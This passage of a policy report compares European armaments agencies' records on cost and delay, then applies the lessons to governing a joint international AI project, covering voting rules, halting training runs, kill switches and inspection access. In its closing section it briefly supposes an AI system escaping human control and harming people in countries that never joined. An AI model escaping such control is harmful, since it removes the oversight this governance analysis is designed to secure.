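The British ministry wanted future upgrades to take half as long. It is hard to tell whether it succeeded, because most public information on later upgrades comes from contract announcements, which rarely give the date when the states first asked industry for a change. NATO's audits of NETMA's accounts do not cover the speed of decisions. In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged GCAP to avoid the Typhoon programme's mistakes (UK Parliament's *Global Combat Air Program GCAP* (2025)).

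The partners have simplified some of their contracts. A five-year support agreement brought several older contracts together, as Airforce Technology reported.

Progress has been slow on the largest upgrade, the Long Term Evolution, which is meant to keep the Typhoon useful into the 2060s. NETMA awarded the first study contracts in 2019. The first contracts to develop the technology followed five years later, according to Jennings in *NETMA launches Eurofighter LTE activities*. That phase was due to last three years, so it should end in about 2027, eight years after the studies began.

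The upgrade covers the cockpit, the mission and flight-control computers, communications and weapons control, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Eurofighter secures future with long-term evolution technology contract*. Governments might reasonably want long studies before they pay for a change so much larger than adding a bomb, but there is no sign in the dates that the partners have learned to move quickly.

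In February 2026 NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH announced a contract for a kit that changes the aircraft's aerodynamics. NETMA's general manager, Simon Ellard, said the kit would speed up the integration of new weapons and allow heavier loads, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Eurofighter and NETMA sign contract to advance aerodynamic upgrade*. Janes reported that no partner had yet committed to the kit and that the announcement gave no date for bringing it into service. Separating development from purchase lets the states start work before they have all decided whether to buy the kit.

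Britain has kept control of some of its own upgrades. In the 2011 audit, a new radar was only a future plan. By December 2022, according to a Ministry of Defence letter (2022), Britain was managing its version, the European Common Radar System Mark 2, through its own budget and approvals. National control has not guaranteed speed, since the radar was still unfinished more than a decade after the audit.

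The states have also become less dependent on each other when they order aircraft. In 2009 NETMA signed a single €9 billion production contract for 112 Typhoons for all four partners, according to Aviation Today's *Groups ink pact for Eurofighter Typhoons* (2009). More recently, Germany has ordered 20, Spain 25 and Italy up to 24, according to ASDNews' *Eurofighter welcomes Türkiye as new partner with order 20 Typhoon jets* (2025). Britain was not part of these orders, and the other three did not have to wait until it wanted more aircraft.

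## Did agency design change cost and schedule?

The Typhoon audits show what went wrong under one agency, but not whether another would have done better with the same aircraft. Comparisons between programmes are the next best evidence. Auditors and economists have compared joint projects with national ones, and small partnerships with large ones, but comparisons between OCCAR and the NATO agencies are much harder to find.

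### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare weapons similar in technology, number of partners and period but managed by different agencies. The closest pair is probably the Tiger, a Franco-German attack helicopter, and the NH90. France and Germany take part in both programmes, and Airbus Helicopters is the main manufacturer of both aircraft, but OCCAR manages the Tiger and NATO's NAHEMA manages the NH90. Even this comparison is flawed, because the NH90 has more partners and comes in land and naval versions, and the Tiger had been in development for years before OCCAR existed.

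The Aster and Meteor missiles, both made by MBDA, are another possible pair. OCCAR manages the Aster. According to the Cour des comptes, Britain runs the programme for the Meteor, an air-to-air missile, on behalf of six states through an office created for the purpose. The pair would allow a comparison between an agency and a lead nation, but the Aster is older and has fewer partners.

*International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform* (DeVore, 2014) examines the five combat aircraft projects that European states had undertaken together since the 1950s. Comparing only combat aircraft reduces the differences in technology between projects, but a fighter from the 1960s still has little in common with one from the 1990s, and five projects are a small sample.

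Auditors usually compare the final cost with the cost that governments approved, so an overrun can reflect a poor forecast as well as poor management. Suppose one agency budgets €10 billion for an aircraft and spends €12 billion, while another budgets €14 billion for the same aircraft and spends all of it. The first agency has a 20 per cent overrun and the second has none, even though the first spent €2 billion less. If officials expect a joint agency to be slow and expensive, and budget for that, its record will look good.

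In 2001 the National Audit Office proposed five performance measures for OCCAR that would avoid some of these problems. For cost, OCCAR would compare its latest estimate for each phase with the sum the partners approved at the start, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. The partners could not normally hide an overrun by approving a higher figure later, and the comparison would exclude the effects of changes in the scope of the joint work. The other measures covered delivery dates, the weapon's performance, and the running costs of the programme offices and the central office. Such figures for OCCAR and the NATO agencies would make the agencies far easier to compare, but would not show whether the first estimates were sensible.

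There are also too few programmes. Suppose delays have a standard deviation of 24 months, which means that roughly two-thirds of programmes fall within 24 months of the average. A researcher compares four OCCAR programmes with three NATO ones. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically affects the difference between the two averages, is:

24 × √(1/4 + 1/3) = 18.3 months

Two equally good agencies could therefore differ by as much as 36 months through luck alone. The researcher would need about 75 programmes under each agency to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 11 months. OCCAR was managing only 24 projects in 2026, and many were very different from each other.

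### How much delay came from working together

The largest British survey suggests that co-operation causes long delays on some programmes and none on many others. For its 2001 review, the National Audit Office surveyed the managers of all Britain's joint equipment programmes. The 36 programmes that were still buying equipment were on average 28 months late, and the managers blamed 11 of those months on co-operation. But only 12 programmes reported any such delay. If the average covers all 36, those 12 lost an average of about 33 months to co-operation.

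Many of these delays began outside the joint offices. The biggest single cause was the way the companies had organised themselves, which delayed six programmes by a total of 78 months. For example, a naval air-defence missile programme lost 19 months because the joint venture formed by British, French and Italian companies was too weak to act as prime contractor. Seven programmes lost another 110 months because partners were slow to commit to the next phase or could not find the money when it was due. The Medium Range TRIGAT missile fell two years behind because the governments had underestimated how long it would take to agree on arrangements for later phases and get them approved at home.

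These causes account for 188 of the roughly 400 months of delay that managers blamed on co-operation. A stronger agency might have rejected a weak joint venture, but it could not have made a finance ministry release money. The figures also depend on the judgement of the managers, who may find it easier to blame a foreign partner than a bad plan.

The survey found a much smaller effect on cost. Managers attributed £145 million of a £1.3 billion development overrun to co-operation. The auditors described this as two per cent, but it is 11 per cent of the £1.3 billion they reported. About £100 million of the £145 million came from changing Eurofighter's requirements after Germany became worried about the cost.

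The auditors concluded that the British ministry allowed for the extra cost of co-operation when it approved programmes. If so, the survey could not detect the costs the ministry had expected. In the later Typhoon audit, auditors attributed part of a much larger increase to joint arrangements.

### Joint projects compared with national ones

Davies (2016), in *Sovereignty and Collaboration*, found that national projects did slightly worse than joint ones, which suggests that joint decisions were not the main cause of trouble. Davies, a Royal Air Force officer, used British auditors' annual reviews of 58 major projects from 1999 to 2013, with a total approved cost of £90 billion.

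| Measure | National projects | Collaborative projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the cost comparison | 31 | 22 |
| Average final cost | 5% above approval | 5% below approval |
| Average delay | 22 months | 17 months |
| More than three years late | At least 5 | 4 |

This is weak evidence for joint agencies, because many of the collaborative projects did not have one. Davies counted purchases of ready-made equipment from abroad as collaborative, and these tended to arrive on time and on budget because someone else had already developed the product. All five collaborative projects that exceeded their budgets were joint developments.

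The averages are also distorted when a state leaves a project, because it then spends less than planned. The Boxer, then called the Multi-Role Armoured Vehicle, is among the projects furthest below budget in Davies's chart. Britain left the programme before production, and Germany and the Netherlands ordered the vehicle without Britain in 2006.

Failed co-operation can also make national projects look worse. Britain built the Type 45 destroyer after two attempts to develop a warship with other countries failed. The first ship entered service in July 2010, 32 months later than Britain had forecast when it approved the project. A comparison of project delays counts those 32 months against national procurement but omits the years Britain lost on the two joint projects. In the meantime, the navy had to keep its old destroyers in service, at an estimated cost of £195 million.

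The five-month difference in average delay could easily be due to chance. If delays have the same 24-month standard deviation as before, groups of 31 and 22 projects could differ by up to 13 months even if co-operation had no effect. Davies also warns that the results are not statistically significant.

The study's more useful data come from official summaries of why each project's cost or schedule changed. Technical problems led to 128 changes in cost and 55 in schedule, and affected national projects about twice as much as collaborative ones. Procurement procedures, the category that includes joint contracting, caused a similar number of changes in both groups. This suggests that procedures were not the main difference between national and collaborative projects. However, a count of changes gives a one-month delay the same weight as a two-year one, so a few very slow joint decisions could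 still have seriously delayed collaborative projects.

National control does not prevent large overruns either. Britain's cost for the A400M rose by 34 per cent in four years, but the costs of its Astute submarines and Queen Elizabeth aircraft carriers, both national projects, rose by more than 50 per cent.

### Do more partners make a programme slower?

An agency with more members has more governments to consult, so we might expect it to take longer and cost more. A rule of thumb in defence economics is that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. British officials' forecasts, which the National Audit Office collected, fit this rule closely. The table gives the forecast cost of joint development as a percentage of the cost of a national alternative.

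| Partners | Programme | Forecast | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | TRACER armoured vehicle | 141% | 141% |
| 2 | Merlin helicopter | 143% | 141% |
| 3 | Tornado | 161% | 173% |
| 3 | Common New Generation Frigate | 179% | 173% |
| 4 | Eurofighter | 196% | 200% |

Under this rule, each of four equal partners pays half of what a national project would cost, and a fifth partner would reduce that only to 45 per cent. The saving from each new partner soon becomes small, but each one adds another veto if decisions are unanimous. The rule closely fits forecasts that officials made when governments approved the programmes. If the officials used a similar rule to make those forecasts, the fit is not evidence of what the programmes actually cost.

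Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, studied actual development times using a statistical analysis of a limited sample of projects and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They found no evidence that more partners slowed development, although they had trouble getting good data. Their result challenges the common view that co-operation becomes inefficient with more than two nations.

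It does not rule out a moderate effect. If each government takes 40 days on average to approve a contract, as in the earlier example, two partners need 60 days and four need 83. Over 20 decisions made one after another, the two extra partners would add about 15 months. A delay of that size could easily go undetected in a small sample, especially as large and difficult projects tend to attract more partners.

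Airbus is also an imperfect comparison for a weapons programme. It sells airliners to airlines, so it does not need several defence ministries to agree on each design change. Its record is better evidence that companies from several countries can work together efficiently than that governments can.

### The record of seven programmes

According to Defense News' *Is European cooperation a drag on arms programs* (2018), the French auditors studied the Aster missile, the A400M, the Tiger, the NH90, the FREMM frigate and an aircraft carrier. They found that the technology was generally advanced, but that the programmes were costly and delayed. The findings cover programmes under both OCCAR and NATO, so they do not favour either.

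The table gives that general verdict for the Tiger, FREMM and NH90, and more specific results for the other programmes. A dash means a figure is missing, not that there was no delay.

| Programme | Managed through | Cost compared with approval | Delay | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A400M | OCCAR | British cost up 34% in four years | First flight more than 14 months late | Davies, 2016; Masseret and Gautier, 2009 |
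| Tiger | OCCAR | Generally costly | Delays | Defense News, 2018 |
| FREMM | OCCAR | Generally costly | Delays | Defense News, 2018 |
| Boxer, first 200 Dutch vehicles | OCCAR | Within budget | Some years | Dutch government, 2026 |
| Tornado | NATO agency | Development forecast at 161% of a national project; final cost – | – | National Audit Office, 2001 |
| Eurofighter, British share | NATO agency | Approved: £16.7 billion for 232 aircraft; expected in 2011: £20.2 billion for 160 | 54 months | Typhoon audit, 2011 |
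| NH90 | NATO agency | Generally costly | Delays | Defense News, 2018 |

Programmes run by the same organisation under the same treaty can have very different results. OCCAR managed both the Boxer, which stayed within its budget, and the A400M, which cost far more than its original price.

The two projects also started at different stages of design. Britain approved Eurofighter's development in 1987, when many technical problems were still unknown. The Dutch Boxer project dates from 2006, more than six years after OCCAR took on the vehicle's development. Keeping to a budget is much easier when the design already exists. Eurofighter's production also stayed within budget, but only because Britain bought fewer aircraft, whereas the Netherlands received all 200 of its vehicles.

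Delays have costs that these figures mostly leave out. The Cour des comptes explains that companies must keep teams and factories assigned to a late project for longer, while governments pay to keep old equipment in service. The armed forces also lose the use of the new weapon. Davies cites an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that the loss from Typhoon's delay could be as much as £4.5 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how much a country would have needed the aircraft.

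### Why the agency is hard to separate from everything else

OCCAR's effect on cost and schedule is hard to judge, first because it inherited its early programmes. The National Audit Office noted in 2001 that OCCAR had begun with Franco-German projects that were already well advanced, and expected OCCAR's procedures to have little effect on them. The COBRA radar was already 42 months late when it joined OCCAR in February 1999, so it would be unfair to blame OCCAR for that delay.

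OCCAR does not deserve all the credit for later improvements either. After COBRA moved to OCCAR, Britain cut its national project staff by more than half, which the auditors described as an early sign of tangible benefits. But the move came when the partners committed to production, and Britain might have needed fewer people at that stage anyway.

The states' requirements affect cost and schedule at least as much as agency design does. France and Italy both wanted a FREMM frigate, but their navies disagreed about crew size. The French ship has a crew of 109 and carries one helicopter, while the Italian one has nearly 150 people and carries two. This disagreement helped to turn one programme into two very different ships, so sharing an agency could not give the partners the savings of a single design.

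France and Germany had similar trouble with armoured vehicles. They disagreed about how infantry should fight, which was one of the main reasons France developed its own vehicle while Germany developed the Boxer. The Cour des comptes argues that agreement on military doctrine, requirements and timing has to come before successful co-operation and never results from it. If so, states that already agree may find it easy both to set up a good agency and to finish on time, and the agency could then get the credit for an agreement it did not produce.

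Programmes differ in their companies and contracts as well as their agencies. When the Assemblée nationale began an inquiry in 2012–13, France was taking part in 24 joint programmes, each with its own institutional and industrial arrangements. The A400M and Eurofighter, for example, had different agencies, types of contract and types of supplier. If one programme does better than another, the reason could be the agency, the contract, the manufacturer or some combination.

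An agency's formal powers may not match its real ones. The National Audit Office had reliable staffing figures for 13 joint projects, and on just over half of them Britain had more people in its own project office than in the joint one. National offices also kept informal links with companies in their own countries, which sometimes weakened the joint office's authority. Two programmes could therefore formally have the same kind of agency while national officials ran one of them.

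The best way around these problems is to study a programme that changed its management but kept the same weapon and partners. European production of the Multiple Launch Rocket System seems to be such a case. Germany managed it for the other partners at first, but the partners found this unsatisfactory and set up a joint project office in 1990. Most of the delay had already occurred by then. Long negotiations over work share and affordability had delayed the first European deliveries until 1989, and the launcher entered British service in December 1990, 53 months late.

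The new office had no legal status, so Germany kept signing the contracts and handling the money. A second version of the weapon, with rockets that carry anti-tank mines, entered British service in December 1995, 60 months late. Some of that delay presumably began before 1990. The change of management therefore came too late and was too limited to show whether a joint office works better than a lead nation.

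### What the Boxer shows about OCCAR

The Boxer is the best-documented case in OCCAR's favour. The Dutch defence ministry's final evaluation covers the first order of 200 vehicles, the last of which arrived in 2020. According to the explanatory memorandum from the Tweede Kamer, the vehicle meets its requirements well. Tests revealed some technical defects, which OCCAR got the supplier to repair at the supplier's expense. According to the memorandum, OCCAR's technical and organisational knowledge also helped a complicated project in which several different modules fit on the same basic vehicle.

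In July 2026, the Dutch government told parliament that the project had stayed within its budget but taken some years longer than planned. It said that the delay had caused no clear harm, and that using OCCAR had saved Germany and the Netherlands work without adding bureaucracy.

The repairs are useful evidence of what OCCAR did, and they matter because a customer that accepts faulty vehicles can face years of extra cost. They show that a joint agency can enforce a contract, at least when two states take part and the product works reasonably well. On the NH90, by contrast, France and Germany had to intervene directly and suspend payments.

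But the Dutch account does not show that OCCAR did better than another buyer would have. A national procurement office with the same contract might also have made the supplier pay. The supplier's obligation to repair defects matters as much as the agency that enforces it. Staying within budget also does not show that the original price was low.

The source may also be biased, because the ministry that chose to use OCCAR carried out the evaluation, and the government was citing it to persuade parliament to support joining the organisation. However, the government admitted that the project was late, which did not help its case. The account is probably right about the main events but less reliable on how much OCCAR contributed to the result.

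The Dutch parliament had asked whether each current OCCAR project was on time and within budget. The government answered only for the three that involved the Netherlands. Two of these were still in the study phase, and the government said it had little to report on their progress. The answer therefore gave a result for only one of OCCAR's 24 projects, and that project's success doesn't show how the others are doing.

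### Which effects have good evidence behind them

The best-supported finding is that joint programmes can lose years while governments approve the next phase, find money or renegotiate after a partner changes its plans. The British survey, the Typhoon audits and France's Cour des comptes all found such delays. The Cour des comptes also found that joint decisions, which often require unanimity, are slower and less predictable than national ones, but it did not compare different types of agency.

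There is also good evidence that weak industrial arrangements cause delays. They were the largest single cause reported in the British survey, and Eurofighter's flight-control software is a well-documented example. An agency can reduce this risk only if the governments let it reject poor arrangements, including those that protect their own companies.

A standing agency plausibly saves its members staff and helps them enforce contracts. The COBRA and Boxer programmes both suggest this, but neither has a good comparison. The French auditors also wanted France to give OCCAR a larger role, according to Defense News. Their recommendation carries some weight because they had examined several OCCAR programmes, although their general finding of high costs and delays applied to those programmes too. Giving an agency more power to approve small changes would probably also save time by reducing the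 wait for national consent.

No one has tested whether OCCAR delivers weapons faster or more cheaply than a NATO agency, or what effect it has to use weighted voting, which does not cover decisions within a programme. The global balance might reduce costs by letting OCCAR choose better suppliers, but no public data exist to test this.

The National Audit Office reported programmes' voting rules and their delays separately and did not compare them. It found 34 programmes that required unanimity, three that used a simple majority, two a qualified majority, three proportional voting and two some other procedure. Only eight programmes therefore used voting that did not give every state a veto, so one badly delayed project could have changed the result of a comparison.

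## What this implies for a joint international AI project

In a joint AI project, as in a joint weapons programme, several governments would pay, a few companies would have most of the expertise, and national representatives would have to agree on what to build. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several ways for states to develop advanced AI together. The proposals differ on who could join and who would do the work, and some leave out how the members would vote.

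### Two proposals from 2023

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described two bodies that could do technical work. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would buy access to advanced systems from AI developers, or pay for new ones, and distribute the technology to its members. An AI Safety Project would have its own computers and engineers and study models that developers agreed to share. The Project's membership would eventually be broad, whereas the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Ho and colleagues set no voting rule for either body.

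Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, went much further and proposed a single international laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Any country could join and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems.

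This proposal has no voting rule either, although the laboratory would have to stop building if it could not prove its systems safe. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, proposes letting work proceed once world leaders and AI experts have found it safe and beneficial, but a board would still need a rule for how many of them must agree.

### CERN for AI and other plans

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has called for an AI institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other states could become partial members, without votes or access to sensitive work.

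A board of political representatives would control strategy and leave daily management to an executive director. A country's voting power could depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Admitting more countries could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders. The plan leaves the exact thresholds to negotiation. It also includes a procedure for suspending or expelling members, which, according to the plan, many international institutions lack.

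*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed a partnership of mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. It estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The partners would pool computers, researchers and data, and avoid relying on foreign-owned computers. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposed an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would give away its basic models.

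Cost estimates vary widely. Petropoulos and colleagues budgeted €30–35 billion for the first three years, most of it for data centres. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts the cost of an allied project to build the most advanced AI models at about $500 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that supporters of such projects have not worked out how to withstand American pressure and voters' objections at the same time.

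### How Intelsat's members voted

Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, is a better test of weighted voting than OCCAR because it used weighted votes for budgets, contracts and launches.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's original voting rules. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's votes reflected its expected use of the system, and the United States started with 60.1 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites, the extra 12.5 per cent fell to 8.5 per cent if the members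 had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The United States had a veto throughout, because its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. It got the type of satellite it wanted, which stayed above one point on the Earth and worked with simpler ground stations, partly because of its votes and partly because it had the best technology. Most decisions were unanimous, but the voting weights still mattered because they determined whose agreement was necessary.

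The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), based votes on investment, which in turn followed use. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. If the governors could not agree unanimously, they had two ways to settle a matter of substance:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it
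- all the governors except three could approve it, whatever their share of the votes

On a board of 20, therefore, 17 governors could overrule the United States. It could defeat a proposal only if three other governors also withheld their support.

Smaller investors had little say under either agreement. During the negotiations, Kuwait objected that fewer than ten countries would control over two-thirds of the shares, according to *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). The 1971 agreement created an assembly in which every state had one vote, but on general policy the assembly could only make recommendations.

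### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI and includes a draft treaty. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that followed the project's rules would share 10 per cent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except companies, which would have no vote.

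A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a contractor or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition is important. If companies buy all of the last 23 per cent of the equity, only the other 77 per cent carries votes. If the project calculates voting shares from that 77 per cent, the United States has 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. Its allies would then depend entirely on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

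Investment can also be a poor measure of power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are currently essential for making advanced chips, yet the Netherlands might have about 2 per cent of the votes. The Netherlands could get more by threatening to withhold the machines than by voting.

### Five decisions under three rules

Suppose six states set up an AI project. The table gives each state's share of the investment and its votes under a system like OCCAR's.

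| State | Votes, OCCAR system | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% |
| B | 10 | 20% |
| C | 10 | 15% |
| D | 8 | 12% |
| E | 5 | 8% |
| F | 5 | 5% |

Under OCCAR's rule, ten opposing votes defeat a proposal. For investment-weighted voting, we assume that a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes. The next table shows the result under each rule when particular states oppose a decision and all the others support it.

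| Proposal | Opposed | Unanimity | OCCAR's rule | Investment-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a large training run | D | Fails | Passes | Passes with 88% |
| Halt a run | A | Fails | Fails | Fails with 60% |
| Release a model | E and F | Fails | Fails | Passes with 87% |
| Admit a member | C | Fails | Fails | Passes with 85% |
| Replace the director | B | Fails | Fails | Passes with 80% |

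**Approving a training run.** A training run is the long computation that produces a model. If approval must be unanimous, any member can block the run, including F, which pays only 5 per cent of the cost. Investment-weighted voting makes approval much easier, but A still has a veto.

**Halting a run.** If a run continues until the members vote to stop it, unanimity lets any one of them keep it going. Even under investment-weighted voting, A can do so against the wishes of the other five. A project that requires unanimity for all important decisions would therefore be cautious about starting a run but would find it hard to stop a dangerous one.

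The members could reverse this by making approval expire, so that a run stops unless they renew it. The table gives the chance that the run stops if each state independently has an even chance of wanting to stop it.

| Rule | If members must vote to stop | If members must vote to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2% | 98% |
| OCCAR's rule | 6% | 94% |
| Investment-weighted | 30% | 70% |

In this example, the fallback outcome matters more than the voting rule. Real governments would see the same test results, so their views would not be independent, but the effect would still be in the same direction.

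Letting approvals expire can be expensive, because the computing cluster may sit idle until members renew them. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. If it lasts four years, each idle month wastes about $430 million. If renewal required unanimity, F could demand concessions every time. One compromise is to let any two members pause a run for a month, after which it resumes unless a larger group votes to keep it stopped.

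Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of all founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each could use them alone, any founder could halt a run regardless of the voting rule. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also give a small state a powerful threat.

**Releasing a model.** The members can later release a model they have withheld, but they can't undo publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can copy them. This is a reason to require more agreement for a release than for a pause. In the example, investment-weighted voting lets four states publish a model that E and F consider dangerous.

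A vote also means little if one member already has a complete copy of the model's weights. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to co-operate to unlock them, if this is technically possible.

**Admitting a member.** Under investment-weighted voting, a new member changes every member's voting power. If a seventh state adds 25 per cent to the project's capital, A's share falls from 40 to 32 per cent and A loses its veto. A therefore has a reason to keep out a rich partner, and it can, because admission requires its votes. Intelsat's interim agreements avoided much of this problem by capping new members' combined votes at 17 per cent.

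**Replacing the director.** If B nominated the director, both unanimity and OCCAR's rule let B block the removal of a director who performs poorly. A fixed term reduces this problem because the director leaves when it ends unless the members agree to a reappointment. Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, the board could replace the executive director, who would choose the rest of the leadership.

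### Owning a laboratory or hiring one

A project that owned its laboratory could inspect the work without negotiating access. It would also avoid relying on a contractor whose shareholders wanted a quick release. MAGIC follows this approach, while Petropoulos and colleagues would combine in-house teams with outside research programmes.

A joint AI project would have difficulty finding staff. EuroHPC, a European supercomputing body with the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues recommend, had only 36 staff when auditors reviewed its 2023 accounts, and it said that specialists were scarce. Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of these researchers already have good jobs, and a new laboratory would need to attract a large group of them at about the same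 time.

Forethought instead proposes hiring one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paying them to do training runs three or ten times larger than they otherwise would. This would be faster, but as with Eurofighter, very few other companies could take over the work. Before choosing a contractor, the project should therefore settle what its inspectors would be allowed to see.

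A joint AI project should avoid OCCAR's practice of leaving inspections largely to national authorities. If the project hired an American company under that arrangement, American officials would inspect a supplier on which their own country's lead in AI depended. The other members might learn of a dangerous result only if those officials or the company told them.

A contract could give the project's own staff direct access to training records, safety tests and computer use. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose two boards of independent experts, one to audit whether the institution keeps to its mission and the other to audit its safety and security rules.

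An inspector with full access could copy the model, but Ho and colleagues point out that different work needs different levels of access. Researchers can develop safety tests by sending a model questions through an ordinary software connection. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model will often do. Inspectors deciding whether to halt a current training run need to examine the newest model, but a small team could do this inside the company's secure facilities.

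### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between an AI project and a weapons programme is speed. In the earlier example, six governments took 98 days to approve a contract, which would be tolerable for an aircraft that takes 20 years to develop. But Abecassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that some open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain capabilities, so one approval that slow could use up an AI project's whole lead.

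Written rules would also become outdated quickly. The suggested limit for training outside the project was 10²⁴ operations in MAGIC in October 2023 and 10²⁷ in Forethought's draft treaty in January 2026. These are different schemes, but the second limit is a thousand times higher. The 27 months between them is less time than OCCAR's members needed to change their voting list. Forethought's draft would let the project adjust its limit without amending the treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues propose agreeing in advance which AI capabilities should trigger stricter oversight.

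Most of the money in a fighter programme goes on production, which gives partners factories to share out. An AI model has no production line, and once it exists, every member can have a copy at little extra cost. This makes the benefits easier to share, although members would still compete for data centres and research jobs. Forethought proposes putting half the computing capacity in the United States and spreading the rest among the other founders, which is a simple form of work share.

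Because AI models are easy to copy, a state's departure is also more dangerous. A state that quits Eurofighter cannot take the other three countries' production lines with it, but a state that quits an AI project might take the model. Notice periods and financial penalties would not solve this problem.

AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies, mostly in one country. Eurofighter's partners each had an aircraft industry, so each could contribute something the others valued. Many members of an AI project would bring mainly money, electricity or chips. They would find it harder than Eurofighter's partners did to judge the contractor's claims, and the country with the leading companies could more credibly threaten to continue alone.

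The risks of a joint AI project extend beyond its members. A late or faulty aircraft mostly harms the states that bought it, but criminals could misuse a powerful AI model anywhere, and a system that escaped human control could harm people whose governments never joined. Requiring unanimity would protect only the states that have a vote. NATO's airlift organisation promised other allies that they would not have to pay for its accidents, but compensation would be little help after a worldwide disaster. Forethought would offer non-members a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but no vote on whether to release a model.

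### Are armaments agencies the right model?

Armaments agencies are arguably a poor model for a joint AI project. Forethought expects AGI to be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses, which is why it prefers Intelsat as a precedent. An armaments agency also buys a product to an agreed specification, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. And an agency has no power over anyone outside the programme, so if the main danger is that other companies or states will build unsafe systems, a treaty with inspections may be more urgent than another laboratory.

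Others would avoid a state-run project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* favours wide international ownership of shares in AI companies. Governments could still tax extreme gains and hold companies liable for harm. No joint board would have to approve training runs, but a foreign government with a small shareholding would have little power to stop one.

Armaments agencies are worth studying because they deal with problems CERN largely avoids. They manage secret technology with military value, buy it from companies that governments want to protect, and serve members who each need finished weapons by a certain date. CERN's members can publish results without endangering one another in war. Intelsat was successful, but it left military satellites to national programmes and struggled to get technical information from them because of American export controls. An AI project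 could not separate civilian and military uses so easily, because one model might serve both.

The evidence that agency design affects cost and schedule is weak, and it comes from programmes where a wrong decision wasted money or delayed a weapon. It is most relevant to an AI project's funding, contracts and inspection rights, where the incentives are similar. It is much less useful for deciding when to halt a training run or release a model. For those decisions, the founders would need a rule they had tested in exercises before the first large training run, and people who understand the technology.
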